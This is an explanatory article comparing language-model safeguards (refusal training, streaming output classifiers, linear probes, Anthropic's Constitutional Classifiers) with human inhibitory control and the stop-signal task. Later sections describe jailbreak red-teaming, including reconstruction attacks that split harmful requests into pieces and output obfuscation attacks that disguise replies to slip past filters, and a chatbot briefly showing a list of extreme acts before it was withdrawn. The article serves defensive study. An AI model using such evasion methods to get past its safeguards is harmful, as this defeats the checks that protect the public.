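# Suppressing harmful output in language models compared with human inhibitory control

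## What is being compared: safeguards in language models and inhibition in people

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because it learns from an enormous body of human writing, it can reproduce dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, as readily as a recipe for soup. Companies that build these models add safeguards to keep harmful text from reaching users. People can also stop a hand on its way to a hot pan, hold back a rude word, or push away a memory. Psychologists call this ability inhibitory control and have spent decades measuring when it works and when it fails.

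How closely a language model's safeguards resemble human inhibition depends on where they act during text generation, what counts as a failure, and what failures are measured against.

### How a model writes, and where harmful text can be stopped

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the program passes the user's request and the reply so far through a stack of layers, each a large set of arithmetic operations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

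Along the way, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's activations. They never appear in the reply, but they carry information about it, and a simple tool called a linear probe can extract some of that information. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, write the basic version as

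p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W holds the weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Developers set W and b by training the probe on conversations that carry a label, harmful or harmless. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost, and it gives a fresh score at every token. A high score means that the activations contain enough information to detect the concept. It does not prove that the model uses that information when it picks the next word.

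Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort methods for preventing harmful output into control of the training data, changes to the model itself, and guardrails around the finished system. Filtering the training data, if it works, leaves the model with nothing to suppress, so it has little bearing on a comparison with human inhibition.

One safeguard, the classifier, sits outside the model. It is a separate program, or a probe attached to the main model, that scores text for harmfulness. An input classifier scores the user's request and can reject it before the model writes anything. An output classifier scores the reply. Some output classifiers score only the complete reply, while streaming classifiers score it as the model writes. The streaming classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe evaluates tokens in batches and can cut a reply off midway.

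In self-critique, a model writes a draft, and the same model then receives that draft with a set of rules and a request to check the draft against them. The model revises the draft, declines to answer, or leaves the draft unchanged. It performs the check by generating text, just as it wrote the draft. Many models also write working notes before their answer, which users often cannot see, and a model can write and discard a draft entirely within those notes.

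Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists the common methods. Developers can train the model on examples of refusals, reward it for replies that human raters prefer, or use a constitutional approach, in which written principles guide the feedback. The report treats it as an open question whether such methods can be made reliable.

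Suppose a user asks a language model for a poison recipe. Before refusal training, the model might assign a probability of 60% to "First", the opening of the recipe, and 2% to "Sorry". After training, it might assign 0.1% to "First" and 98% to "Sorry". The model now almost always begins with "Sorry", and once that word is in the text, the likely next words are those of a refusal. The model produces this refusal directly, without writing a recipe that something else then removes.

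Only output classifiers and self-critique are literally generate-then-suppress methods, in which a system forms a response and a second process blocks, changes or withdraws it. Refusal training makes the harmful continuation improbable before the model has written any of it. Developers combine these methods, a strategy the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A user who asks for a harmful recipe and doesn't get it therefore often cannot tell which safeguard was responsible, or whether the model had learned the recipe at all.

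### What psychologists mean by inhibition

Psychologists face much the same difficulty with people. Wessel and Anderson, in *Neural mechanisms of domain-general inhibitory control* (2024), define inhibitory control as the ability to suppress "activated, but outdated or otherwise inappropriate representations or processes". The word "activated" matters for the comparison because it means that a representation or process must already be active before a person can inhibit it.

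People may inhibit a movement that has just begun, a word they are about to say, or a memory or thought that a reminder can bring to mind whether or not they want it. Researchers do not yet know whether one mechanism handles all of these. Wessel and Anderson propose that a circuit running from the front of the brain to a small deep structure, the subthalamic nucleus, helps to stop memories as well as movements, but they describe the evidence outside movement as preliminary. The neuroscientist David Badre, in his post *Cognitive Control*, also thinks that people probably have some ability to stop a thought, perhaps by similar means. He adds that attempts to link laboratory measures of stopping with impulsive behaviour in daily life have mostly found weak correlations. Results about stopping hand movements are therefore poor evidence about stopping words or thoughts until researchers test those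 too.

Badre also warns that the absence of an unwanted response does not prove that an inhibitory process stopped it. Someone who walks past a plate of biscuits may have stopped a reach already under way, picked up a coffee instead, or never started to reach. Badre uses "inhibition" only for a process that stops an action or thought already begun. The most convincing evidence comes from stopping a movement. Experimenters can have people begin the movement on every trial and give them no other action to choose, but they cannot control thoughts this closely.

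In *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition* (2007), the psychologist Colin MacLeod defines cognitive inhibition as stopping or overriding a mental process, wholly or partly, with or without intention. This usually makes the process slower or less likely than in some neutral condition, but doesn't abolish it. He attributes part of the confusion to researchers using "inhibition" both for this measured effect and for one theory of its cause.

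*In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) discusses a task in which people name the ink colour of printed words. If they see RED printed in blue and then GREEN printed in red, they take longer to say "red" than if the first word had been unrelated. On the inhibition account, ignoring the word RED suppressed "red", which needs time to recover. MacLeod and colleagues would explain such delays through memory retrieval and resolving conflict between competing responses, without any suppression. Both accounts predict the delay, so the delay alone cannot show which is correct.

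It is somewhat easier to show that there was something to suppress in a language model than in a person, because a developer can keep a record of the draft that a classifier blocked. Refusal training leaves no such draft, so by Badre's standard it looks more like choosing another action than like inhibition.

Streaming classifiers and refusal training loosely parallel two kinds of human inhibition. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a paper on Parkinson's disease, distinguishes reactive inhibition, such as stopping in the road because a fast car appears, from proactive inhibition, such as slowing down on the way to a busy road. A streaming classifier resembles reactive inhibition. Refusal training somewhat resembles proactive inhibition, because the restraint is in place before the danger arrives. But a pedestrian needs effort and attention to hold back at every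 road, while training changes the weights once and the changed weights then shape every reply.

MacLeod and colleagues quote Brunton's 1883 definition of inhibition in physiology, in which one organ stops the function of another, but the second organ keeps its power to act and can use it again as soon as the restraint is removed. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish between suppressing a model's capability and removing it, and they class standard refusal training mainly as suppression. If the capability is still there, there is reason to ask how it might resurface.

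### Five outcomes, and what each has to be measured against

*Leakage* means that suppressed content, or something recognisably close to it, gets out while the suppression is in force. In the white bear experiment, the best-known human example, students trying not to think of a white bear still reported the thought more than once a minute (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, 1987). *Persistence* means that the content stays readable in a system's internal states although it does not appear in the output. *Priming* means that something becomes more likely because someone has just named it than if no one had named it.

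The remaining two terms come from research on thought suppression, the deliberate attempt not to think about something. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) define *immediate enhancement* as thinking about the target more while suppressing it than people told to concentrate on it do. *Rebound* is thinking about the target more after suppression ends than people who did not suppress it first. For immediate enhancement, Wang and colleagues compare suppression with concentration because both are effortful attempts that can fail, whereas a person thinking freely has no goal to miss. This makes the test very demanding, because suppressors who think of the target twice as often as people thinking freely, but less often than people concentrating on it, show no immediate enhancement.

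An imaginary experiment shows the differences. A researcher asks a language model for a short story set on the coast, a hundred times in each of four conditions. The request does not mention lighthouses in the first condition, mentions one in passing in the second, tells the model to write about one in the third, and tells it not to in the fourth. A linear probe checks the model's activations for the concept of a lighthouse. The researcher then withdraws any instruction about lighthouses and asks for a second story. Each figure is an invented count of stories out of a hundred.

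| Condition | First story mentions a lighthouse | Probe detects "lighthouse" during first story | Second story mentions a lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never named | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Named in passing | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Told to write about it | 97 | 99 | 10 |
| Told not to mention it | 5 | 60 | 16 |

In this made-up case, 5 stories contain a lighthouse despite the ban. That count is enough to show leakage, but to tell whether the ban helped, the researcher has to compare it with the condition that named the lighthouse without forbidding it. In that condition 15 stories contain one, so the ban reduced the number by two thirds. Priming is the difference between those 15 stories and the 2 in which a lighthouse appeared by chance. Some priming remains despite the ban, since 5 is still more than 2, so a user who wanted no lighthouses would have done best not to mention them.

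To measure persistence, the researcher compares the model's internal state with its output. The probe detects the concept in 60 of the stories written under the ban, and only 5 mention it, so in at least 55 the concept was detectable inside the model but absent from the text. The never-named condition helps check the probe's accuracy. The probe detects the concept in 4 stories where nobody had raised the subject, and a less accurate probe might do so in 40.

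The results show no immediate enhancement: 5 stories included a lighthouse under the ban, compared with 97 under the instruction to write about one. This measure could hardly have detected the effect, because 97 leaves almost no room for a higher count. A better test would be to count lighthouses per story.

Rebound has to do with the second stories. After the ban, 16 of them mention a lighthouse, against 10 in each of the conditions that had named it without a ban. The rebound is therefore 6. (In laboratory studies with people, both groups usually receive an instruction to think about the target in this second period. The logic of the comparison is the same.)

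If the researcher had used only the never-named condition as a control, the gap of 14 stories (16 against 2) would have combined two effects. Eight of those 14 also appear when the topic is named without a ban, so they come from the naming, and the other 6 are rebound. Had the figure after the ban been 10, there would have been no rebound, but the comparison with "never named" would still have shown a gap of 8. An instruction not to mention something has to name it, which always causes some priming, so only a group that heard the name without the ban can separate the two effects. An output classifier, by contrast, can block a topic without putting its name into the model's input.

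In every case, human or artificial, we can ask whether the suppression holds under pressure, and whether the suppressed content leaks out or comes back more strongly than if nobody had tried to suppress it. The pressure may be a second task that competes for a person's attention, or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

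## Stopping a response already under way: the stop-signal task and filters that read as the model writes

The later a signal to stop arrives, the more of the response has already happened. Psychologists measure this effect with the stop-signal task. Engineers who build streaming classifiers face a version of it whenever a chatbot shows its words as it writes them.

### The stop-signal task

In the usual form of the task, a person sees an arrow on a screen pointing left or right and presses the matching key as fast as they can. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows the arrow, such as a tone or a cross that replaces the arrow, and the person must try not to press.

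The stop-signal delay is the time between the arrow and the signal. People can nearly always stop when the delay is very short, and they nearly always fail when the signal comes just as the finger is about to move. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends adjusting the delay during the session, and most laboratories do. The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop, often by 50 milliseconds, and shortens it after each failure, so the delay settles around the point where the person fails half the time.

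Researchers can't time a successful stop directly, as they can a key press, because it produces no response. To find out how long stopping takes, they need a model of how the stop signal prevents the response.

### A race between going and stopping

Gordon Logan and William Cowan supplied that model in 1984. They treated each stop trial as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process. If the go process finishes first, the person presses the key. If the stop process finishes first, they don't. The time the stop process needs, counted from the stop signal, is the stop-signal reaction time. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, give the simplest version, which treats that time as constant:

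P(failing to stop) = P(T < D + S) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = D + S

Here T is the time the go process takes, f is the distribution of those times, D is the stop-signal delay and S is the stop-signal reaction time. The stop process finishes D + S milliseconds after the arrow appears, so the chance of failing to stop is the share of go responses that finish before then.

Suppose a person's go times are normally distributed with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and that stopping takes them 220 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 420 milliseconds, which is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time. About 21% of go responses are faster than that, so the person fails on about 21% of stop trials. If the signal comes at 300 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 520, and the person fails on about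 58% of stop trials. The failure rate nearly triples even though the person still takes 220 milliseconds to stop.

Researchers reverse the same logic to estimate the stopping time. If this person fails to stop exactly half the time, the stop process must be finishing at their median go time, 500 milliseconds. The delay that produces this failure rate is 280 milliseconds, so stopping takes 220 milliseconds. Real failure rates are rarely exactly half, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the go time at the percentile that matches the failure rate. With 200 go trials and a failure rate of 45%, the researcher subtracts the average delay from the 90th fastest go time.

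Healthy young adults usually take between 175 and 250 milliseconds to stop a response already under way, according to van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie (2022), in *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*. They also describe a study of more than 12,000 people that found longer averages, about 365 milliseconds at ages 18 to 24 and 411 in people over 60.

The model predicts that key presses on failed stop trials will be faster on average than ordinary ones, because only fast go responses finish before the stop process. This difference should shrink as the delay grows. In the example, responses on failed stop trials would average about 363 milliseconds at the 200-millisecond delay and 433 at the 300-millisecond delay, compared with 500 for all go responses. Matzke and colleagues report that many experiments have found this pattern, but some have found departures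 from it, especially at short delays, where few stop trials fail and the averages are unstable.

The calculation also assumes that the go process runs just as it would without a stop signal, and that the finishing times of the go and stop processes are statistically independent. The data on simple stopping mostly fit these assumptions.

*A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions* describes a version of the task that Logan also ran with professional typists, which is closer to producing text than pressing one key. The typists typed a word or a sentence until they got a signal to stop. They were equally likely to stop at any point in it, and stopping took the same time whether or not they had begun typing. Their keystrokes came about 200 milliseconds apart. At that pace, someone with a stopping time of 220 milliseconds would type about one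 more letter after the signal.

Speech gives less opportunity to stop partway. When people said single words in *The interplay between selective and nonselective inhibition during single word production*, a stop signal given after 325 milliseconds came too late on half the trials.

### Missed signals and deliberate slowing

Sometimes the stop process never enters the race because the person didn't notice the signal or didn't take it in. Psychologists call this a trigger failure. Trigger failures explain why some people press the key even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, which should leave them ample time to stop. The simple race model cannot explain this result.

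Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, added these lapses to the model. If q is the probability of a trigger failure, then

P(failing to stop) = q + (1 − q) × P(T < D + S)

They fitted a full version of this model, in which stopping times also vary, to data from healthy volunteers in two earlier experiments, with 13 and 30 participants. Trigger failures averaged around 8 or 9%. These failures set a minimum failure rate that extra time cannot reduce. Leaving them out also misleads researchers, because the standard calculation treats every lapse of attention as evidence of slow stopping. Two groups of patients could appear to stop at different speeds when they really differ in how often they register the signal.

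People can also change their odds of stopping successfully before any signal arrives. When they expect to have to stop, they respond more slowly. Van den Wildenberg and colleagues distinguish this slowing from preparation that speeds up the stop process itself. In one experiment they review, a cue before each trial gave the chance of a stop signal as 0%, 24% or 35%. Go responses slowed with each increase, while stopping times stayed about the same. Other experiments, with different cues, found that people who prepared stopped more quickly. People also tend to slow down on the trial after a stop signal, whether or not they managed to stop.

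The table applies each effect separately to the same imaginary person. The third column adds trigger failures on 9% of stop trials. The last column has no trigger failures, but the person responds 60 milliseconds more slowly on average.

| Stop-signal delay | Failures, simple race | With 9% trigger failures | With go responses 60 ms slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | under 1% | 9% | under 1% |
| 100 ms | 4% | 12% | 1% |
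| 200 ms | 21% | 28% | 8% |
| 300 ms | 58% | 62% | 34% |
| 400 ms | 88% | 90% | 73% |

Slowing down by 60 milliseconds cuts failures at the 200-millisecond delay from 21% to 8%, without any improvement in the ability to stop. This is a nuisance for experimenters, so Verbruggen and colleagues advise them to put stop signals on only a quarter of trials, to tell participants not to wait, and even to explain that the computer will lengthen the delay if they do. Outside the laboratory, waiting is often sensible. A driver who slows down before a traffic light has more time to brake but arrives later. Similarly, a chatbot's operator can gain time to stop a response by holding words back for a moment before showing them, though the user then waits longer to read them.

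### Checking the whole reply, each token or each sentence

Many moderation systems score a reply only once it is complete, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call full detection in *From Judgment to Interference*. This gives the classifier the whole reply to assess, but the operator must then decide when to show it to the user. Hiding the reply until the check is over makes the user wait. If the chatbot instead displays the words as they are generated and withdraws them when the classifier flags the reply, the user may already have read them.

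Users of two chatbots have seen what looked like the second arrangement at work. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing Chat. Under his questioning, the chatbot wrote a list of extreme acts that included engineering a deadly virus, and then a generic error message replaced the list. In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had seen answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as free speech in China, appear and then be replaced by a suggestion to talk about something else. These accounts describe what people saw on a screen, so they can't establish what kind of filter was at work. They do show leakage, because users saw the text before it was removed. The DeepSeek case also illustrates that a filter of this kind will block whatever its operator chooses, whether or not it is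 harmful.

A streaming classifier is meant to stop the reply before it gets that far. The obvious way to build one is to rerun a classifier for complete replies after every new token. Li and colleagues tried this with a version of the language model Qwen2.5 that has 7 billion parameters (the numbers set in training).

They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags):

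F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages this score over the harmful and the harmless replies. The Qwen classifier scored 0.93 on complete replies. Its score fell to 0.79 on replies that were still being written, and it wrongly flagged about 37% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having been trained only on finished text.

Li and colleagues' alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. They assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, and a little under half of the replies were harmful. Marking every word by hand would have been very expensive, so they had a language model pick out the harmful sentences. Software then labelled the nouns, verbs and similar content words in those sentences as harmful, but not words like "of" and "the". This method is rough because a harmless noun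 in a dangerous sentence gets the same label as the name of a poison. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels miss some of what makes a text harmful.

During training, the monitor scores each token and also the reply as a whole. An extra term in the training objective keeps the two consistent by rewarding a high value of

1 − c(reply) + c(reply) × c(token)

where c(reply) is the estimated probability that the whole reply is harmful and c(token) is the highest score of any single token. If the reply scores 1 and no token scores above 0, the value is 0, the worst possible. The monitor can raise it only by finding harmful tokens in replies it scores as harmful. When Li and colleagues removed this term, macro F1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version dropped from 0.98 to 0.93.

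In use, the monitor counts the tokens whose score passes a threshold and halts the reply when the count reaches a preset number, k. A lower k stops replies earlier but produces more false alarms. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, precision on harmful replies rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low k for a children's service, where missing harmful content is worse than interrupting a harmless reply, and a higher one for customer support.

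With the best k for each version, the monitor reached a macro F1 between 0.956 and 0.979, about the same as classifiers that had the full text. It needed on average only the first 18% of a harmful reply's tokens, and it stopped about half of the harmful replies within their first tenth. These results are strong, though the test replies came from the same collection as the training replies. Harmful replies in the collection average roughly 416 words, and 18% of that is about 75 words, which is still enough for the first steps of a set of instructions.

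### Forecasting harm before it appears

A soccer player who starts to stop before the whistle has an advantage, and a filter can gain a similar one by estimating where a reply is heading. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a streaming classifier called StreamGuard. It estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a reply would be, whereas most comparable systems learn to find the point at which a reply has become harmful.

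To create the training data, they took an unfinished reply and had four language models complete it, four times each. Another safety classifier scored all 16 completions between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

v = (1/16) × (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16)

Suppose the question asks for something dangerous and the reply so far is "You will need the following", which contains nothing harmful yet. If 12 of the 16 completions give real instructions and score 1, while the other four become refusals and score 0, the target is the average, 0.75. A reply that so far consists only of "I" could still become instructions or a refusal, and would have a lower target. StreamGuard learns to predict these targets directly, so it doesn't have to generate completions while a user is waiting.

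Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 unsafe replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. They counted an intervention as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version was on time for 92.6% of the replies, late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a strong existing system of similar size, was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard raised false alarms on 4.5% of harmless replies that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as an answer about how to kill a computer process. Qwen3Guard-Stream's rate was about the same.

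The standard for "on time" is generous here, because an intervention can still count after a user could have read most of a harmful sentence. The marked sentence was also the first one in 91% of the replies, so the test provides little evidence about replies that start harmless and become dangerous much later.

Using an average as the target also affects the results. When Kavumba and colleagues used the most harmful of the 16 completions instead, StreamGuard intervened on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. With the least harmful completion, false alarms fell to 4.1% and on-time interventions dropped to 82.5%. Forecasting helps a filter, but the operator still has to decide how many harmless replies to interrupt.

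### What a display buffer changes

With the filters described so far, the user sees every harmful token that the filter needs as evidence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the model's tokens in a buffer until they form a sentence. A second model, also called SentGuard, then checks that sentence along with everything before it, while the main model writes the next sentence out of the user's sight. The user sees a sentence only after it has passed the check.

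On average across five collections of test replies, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. The rates varied by collection. On Safe-RLHF, it caught 98.3% of unsafe replies within two sentences but flagged 15.2% of safe ones, while on BeaverTails it caught 83.5% and flagged 7.9%. Checking whole sentences gives a classifier more information than checking single tokens, but some sentences look alarming until the next one explains them.

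An invented example shows the effect of the buffer. A model writes a reply of 16 ten-token sentences at 40 tokens a second. The first two sentences are harmless. In each later sentence, the third, fifth, eighth and tenth tokens are harmful. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, the average that Yu and colleagues measured for SentGuard.

| Arrangement | Tokens the user sees | Harmful tokens among them | Wait for the first words |
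|---|---|---|---|
| Show at once, check the complete reply, then withdraw it | 160 | 56 | 25 ms |
| Hide everything until the complete reply has passed | 0 | 0 | about 4 seconds |
| Show at once, halt after three harmful tokens | 29 | 3 | 25 ms |
| Sentence buffer, harm caught in the third sentence | 20 | 0 | 286 ms |
| Sentence buffer, harm missed in the third sentence and caught in the fourth | 30 | 4 | 286 ms |

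(For the hidden reply, the wait is how long a user with a harmless request would have to sit in front of an empty screen.)

In the third row, the filter finds its third harmful token at position 28. One more token reaches the screen during the 36 milliseconds of the check, so the user sees 29. If the check took half a second, about 20 more tokens would get through, roughly eight of them harmful. For any filter without a buffer, the amount of text that escapes after the harm begins is approximately

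writing speed × (time until there is enough evidence + time to check and halt)

The sum in brackets corresponds to the delay plus the stopping time in the human task. With a buffer, the system holds the text until the check finishes, so a slow check lengthens the user's wait but doesn't let any text out unchecked.

That wait is usually short. Yu and colleagues replayed test replies at different writing speeds. At 20 to 160 tokens a second, the model took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token sentence. This left enough time to check the previous sentence, so the system added only 36 milliseconds to the whole reply. At 320 tokens a second, the model began to finish sentences before the previous checks were done, and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. These figures exclude the initial wait while the first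 sentence fills the buffer, but few people would notice that in ordinary conversation either.

As the last row of the table shows, a buffer can't stop a harmful sentence that SentGuard passes. It only delays the sentence by a quarter of a second, and the user still sees all of it.

### How far the comparison with a race goes

A filter that displays text immediately is in a race much like Logan and Cowan's. A response is under way, a second process starts later, and the outcome depends on which finishes first. Slowing the response helps in both cases, but the delay in stopping has different causes. A person in the laboratory gets an unmistakable signal and then needs around 200 milliseconds to act on it. The streaming classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues timed needed between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds for a decision, less than the model took to write its next token. Nearly all of a filter's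 delay comes from waiting for enough text to judge, because no signal marks the point where a reply turns harmful.

A closer human parallel is selective stopping, in which people must stop for one signal, such as a high tone, and ignore another, such as a low one. The person has to work out whether the signal means stop, and van den Wildenberg and colleagues note that this usually takes longer than simple stopping. Matzke and colleagues report that in simple stopping, a more demanding go task doesn't slow the stop process. In selective stopping, however, the assumption that going and stopping are independent often fails, especially when the experimenter keeps changing which signals count, apparently because both draw on the same limited capacity. A classifier that runs as a separate program has an advantage under at least this kind of pressure, because it has its own computing power, which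 a difficult question to the chatbot doesn't reduce.

The concept of a trigger failure also applies well to streaming filters. StreamGuard was late for 2.5% of unsafe replies and missed 4.9%, so about two thirds of its failures had nothing to do with speed. A faster classifier or a longer buffer would not have caught the missed replies, just as an earlier stop signal doesn't help a person who never registers it.

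Stopping a chatbot's reply somewhat resembles stopping a movement. Matzke and colleagues describe two models of how monkeys cancel an eye movement. In one, the stop process suppresses the activity that is building towards the movement. In the other, which better explained the animals' behaviour, it cuts off the input that feeds this activity, so the movement never starts. Halting a chatbot works in the second way, because the program stops requesting tokens from the language model and nothing inside the model suppresses the harmful words. Both kinds of stop are also broad. In *Cognitive Control*, Badre describes fast stopping in people as affecting even parts of the body not involved in the movement, and contrasts it with slower processes that can target a particular action. A streaming filter ends the whole reply, including any harmless and useful sentences that would have followed.

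Stopping a response doesn't appear to make it stronger later in either case. People are more hesitant on the trial after a stop signal. An external filter doesn't alter the model's weights, so the same request in a new conversation has the same chance of producing the same text.

The analogy fails most clearly when the chatbot's output is buffered. The operator can hold text back until a classifier has checked it, so stopping harmful output depends only on whether the classifier recognises the harm. People can slow down, but they cannot complete a key press out of sight and inspect it before deciding whether it should happen, so stopping a movement still depends on timing. Speech is closer to buffered output, since people can prepare words silently and change them before saying them.

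People's attention drifts over a long session, and Verbruggen and colleagues warn that extra trials can make measurements worse in patients who find it hard to concentrate. A classifier applies the same calculation to the millionth reply it checks as to the first, but this also means it repeats its mistakes. A harmful text that gets past a fixed classifier once will get past it every time, whereas a person who misses one stop signal may well catch the next. Anyone who finds such a text can reuse it, so systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which also judge text as the model writes it, need testing against people who are deliberately looking for one.

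## Constitutional Classifiers: how an output filter holds up under attack

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published results from tests in which it invited hundreds of people to attack its filters and offered cash prizes to those who got through. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. One leaked answer matters less because making a chemical weapon takes many steps. Someone without training can't tell which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, so they would need a method that works reliably.

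### From a written constitution to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content the filter should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining school chemistry, and the blocked list includes obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's announcement of the system gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

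A language model without refusal training then generated requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful replies, and another model discarded any accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues translated these examples into other languages, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. They also had a model generate attacks from descriptions of existing techniques, and added ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

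When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list and generate new training data. But the classifier learns mostly from a model's predictions of what attackers will write, so synthetic tests alone are weak evidence of how it will perform against inventive people.

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply, both of them language models retrained for the job. At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply when an estimate passes a threshold. A stopped reply can't resume, so one high score anywhere settles the matter. To prepare the classifier for this, Sharma and colleagues defined its prediction at token t during training as

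p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

where s is the score at a single token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. While ω is near 0, the classifier learns from every token separately, which keeps training stable. Once ω reaches 1, only the highest score so far counts, as in real use.

### What attackers achieved in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype built for robustness above all else. The company gave testers ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that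 let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. They tested it on synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. With only Claude's refusal training, 86% of these attacks succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. That increase was too small to distinguish from chance, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

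The 86% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Sharma and colleagues had kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safety training. When they took a random sample of the prompts that human testers had sent to the prototype, only 16% worked on a model without safety training, and 14% worked on a model with it. To get past the classifiers, many testers had reworded their questions so thoroughly that the answers were no longer much use. Adding the input classifier lowered the 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. In both sets of prompts, the classifiers stopped most of what refusal training had let through.

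In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on attempts in more than 300,000 chats. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

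The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have updated them in response to the attacks. Even so, the result shows that a filter can stop nearly everyone for days and still fail against one or two persistent people.

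### Judging the reply together with the request

Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing exposed two kinds of weakness. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model reassembles. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply so that a classifier checking only the reply does not flag it. Both attacks exploit the use of separate classifiers for the request and the reply, because the evidence of harm lies in how the two fit together.

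Disguises that get past the filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, first normally and then under two attacks of this kind. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other, where guessing among four options would score 25%. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues found the gap between 49% and 32% worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

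The remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone and then, as the model writes its reply, scores that reply in the context of the request. A coded phrase that looks harmless in the reply is easier to recognise next to the instruction that set up the code. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced, mainly because it used a larger model to check the replies.

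### A cheap first check

Most conversations with a chatbot are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues first screen conversations with a model about a third of the size and send anything suspicious to the larger classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms from the small model are acceptable, because each one adds some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

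In their tests, the first stage, a small classifier, passed about 10% of traffic on to the large one. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, then 100 exchanges take 100 units in the first stage and 30 in the second, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, the two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

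They therefore replaced the small model with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the chatbot already produces. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

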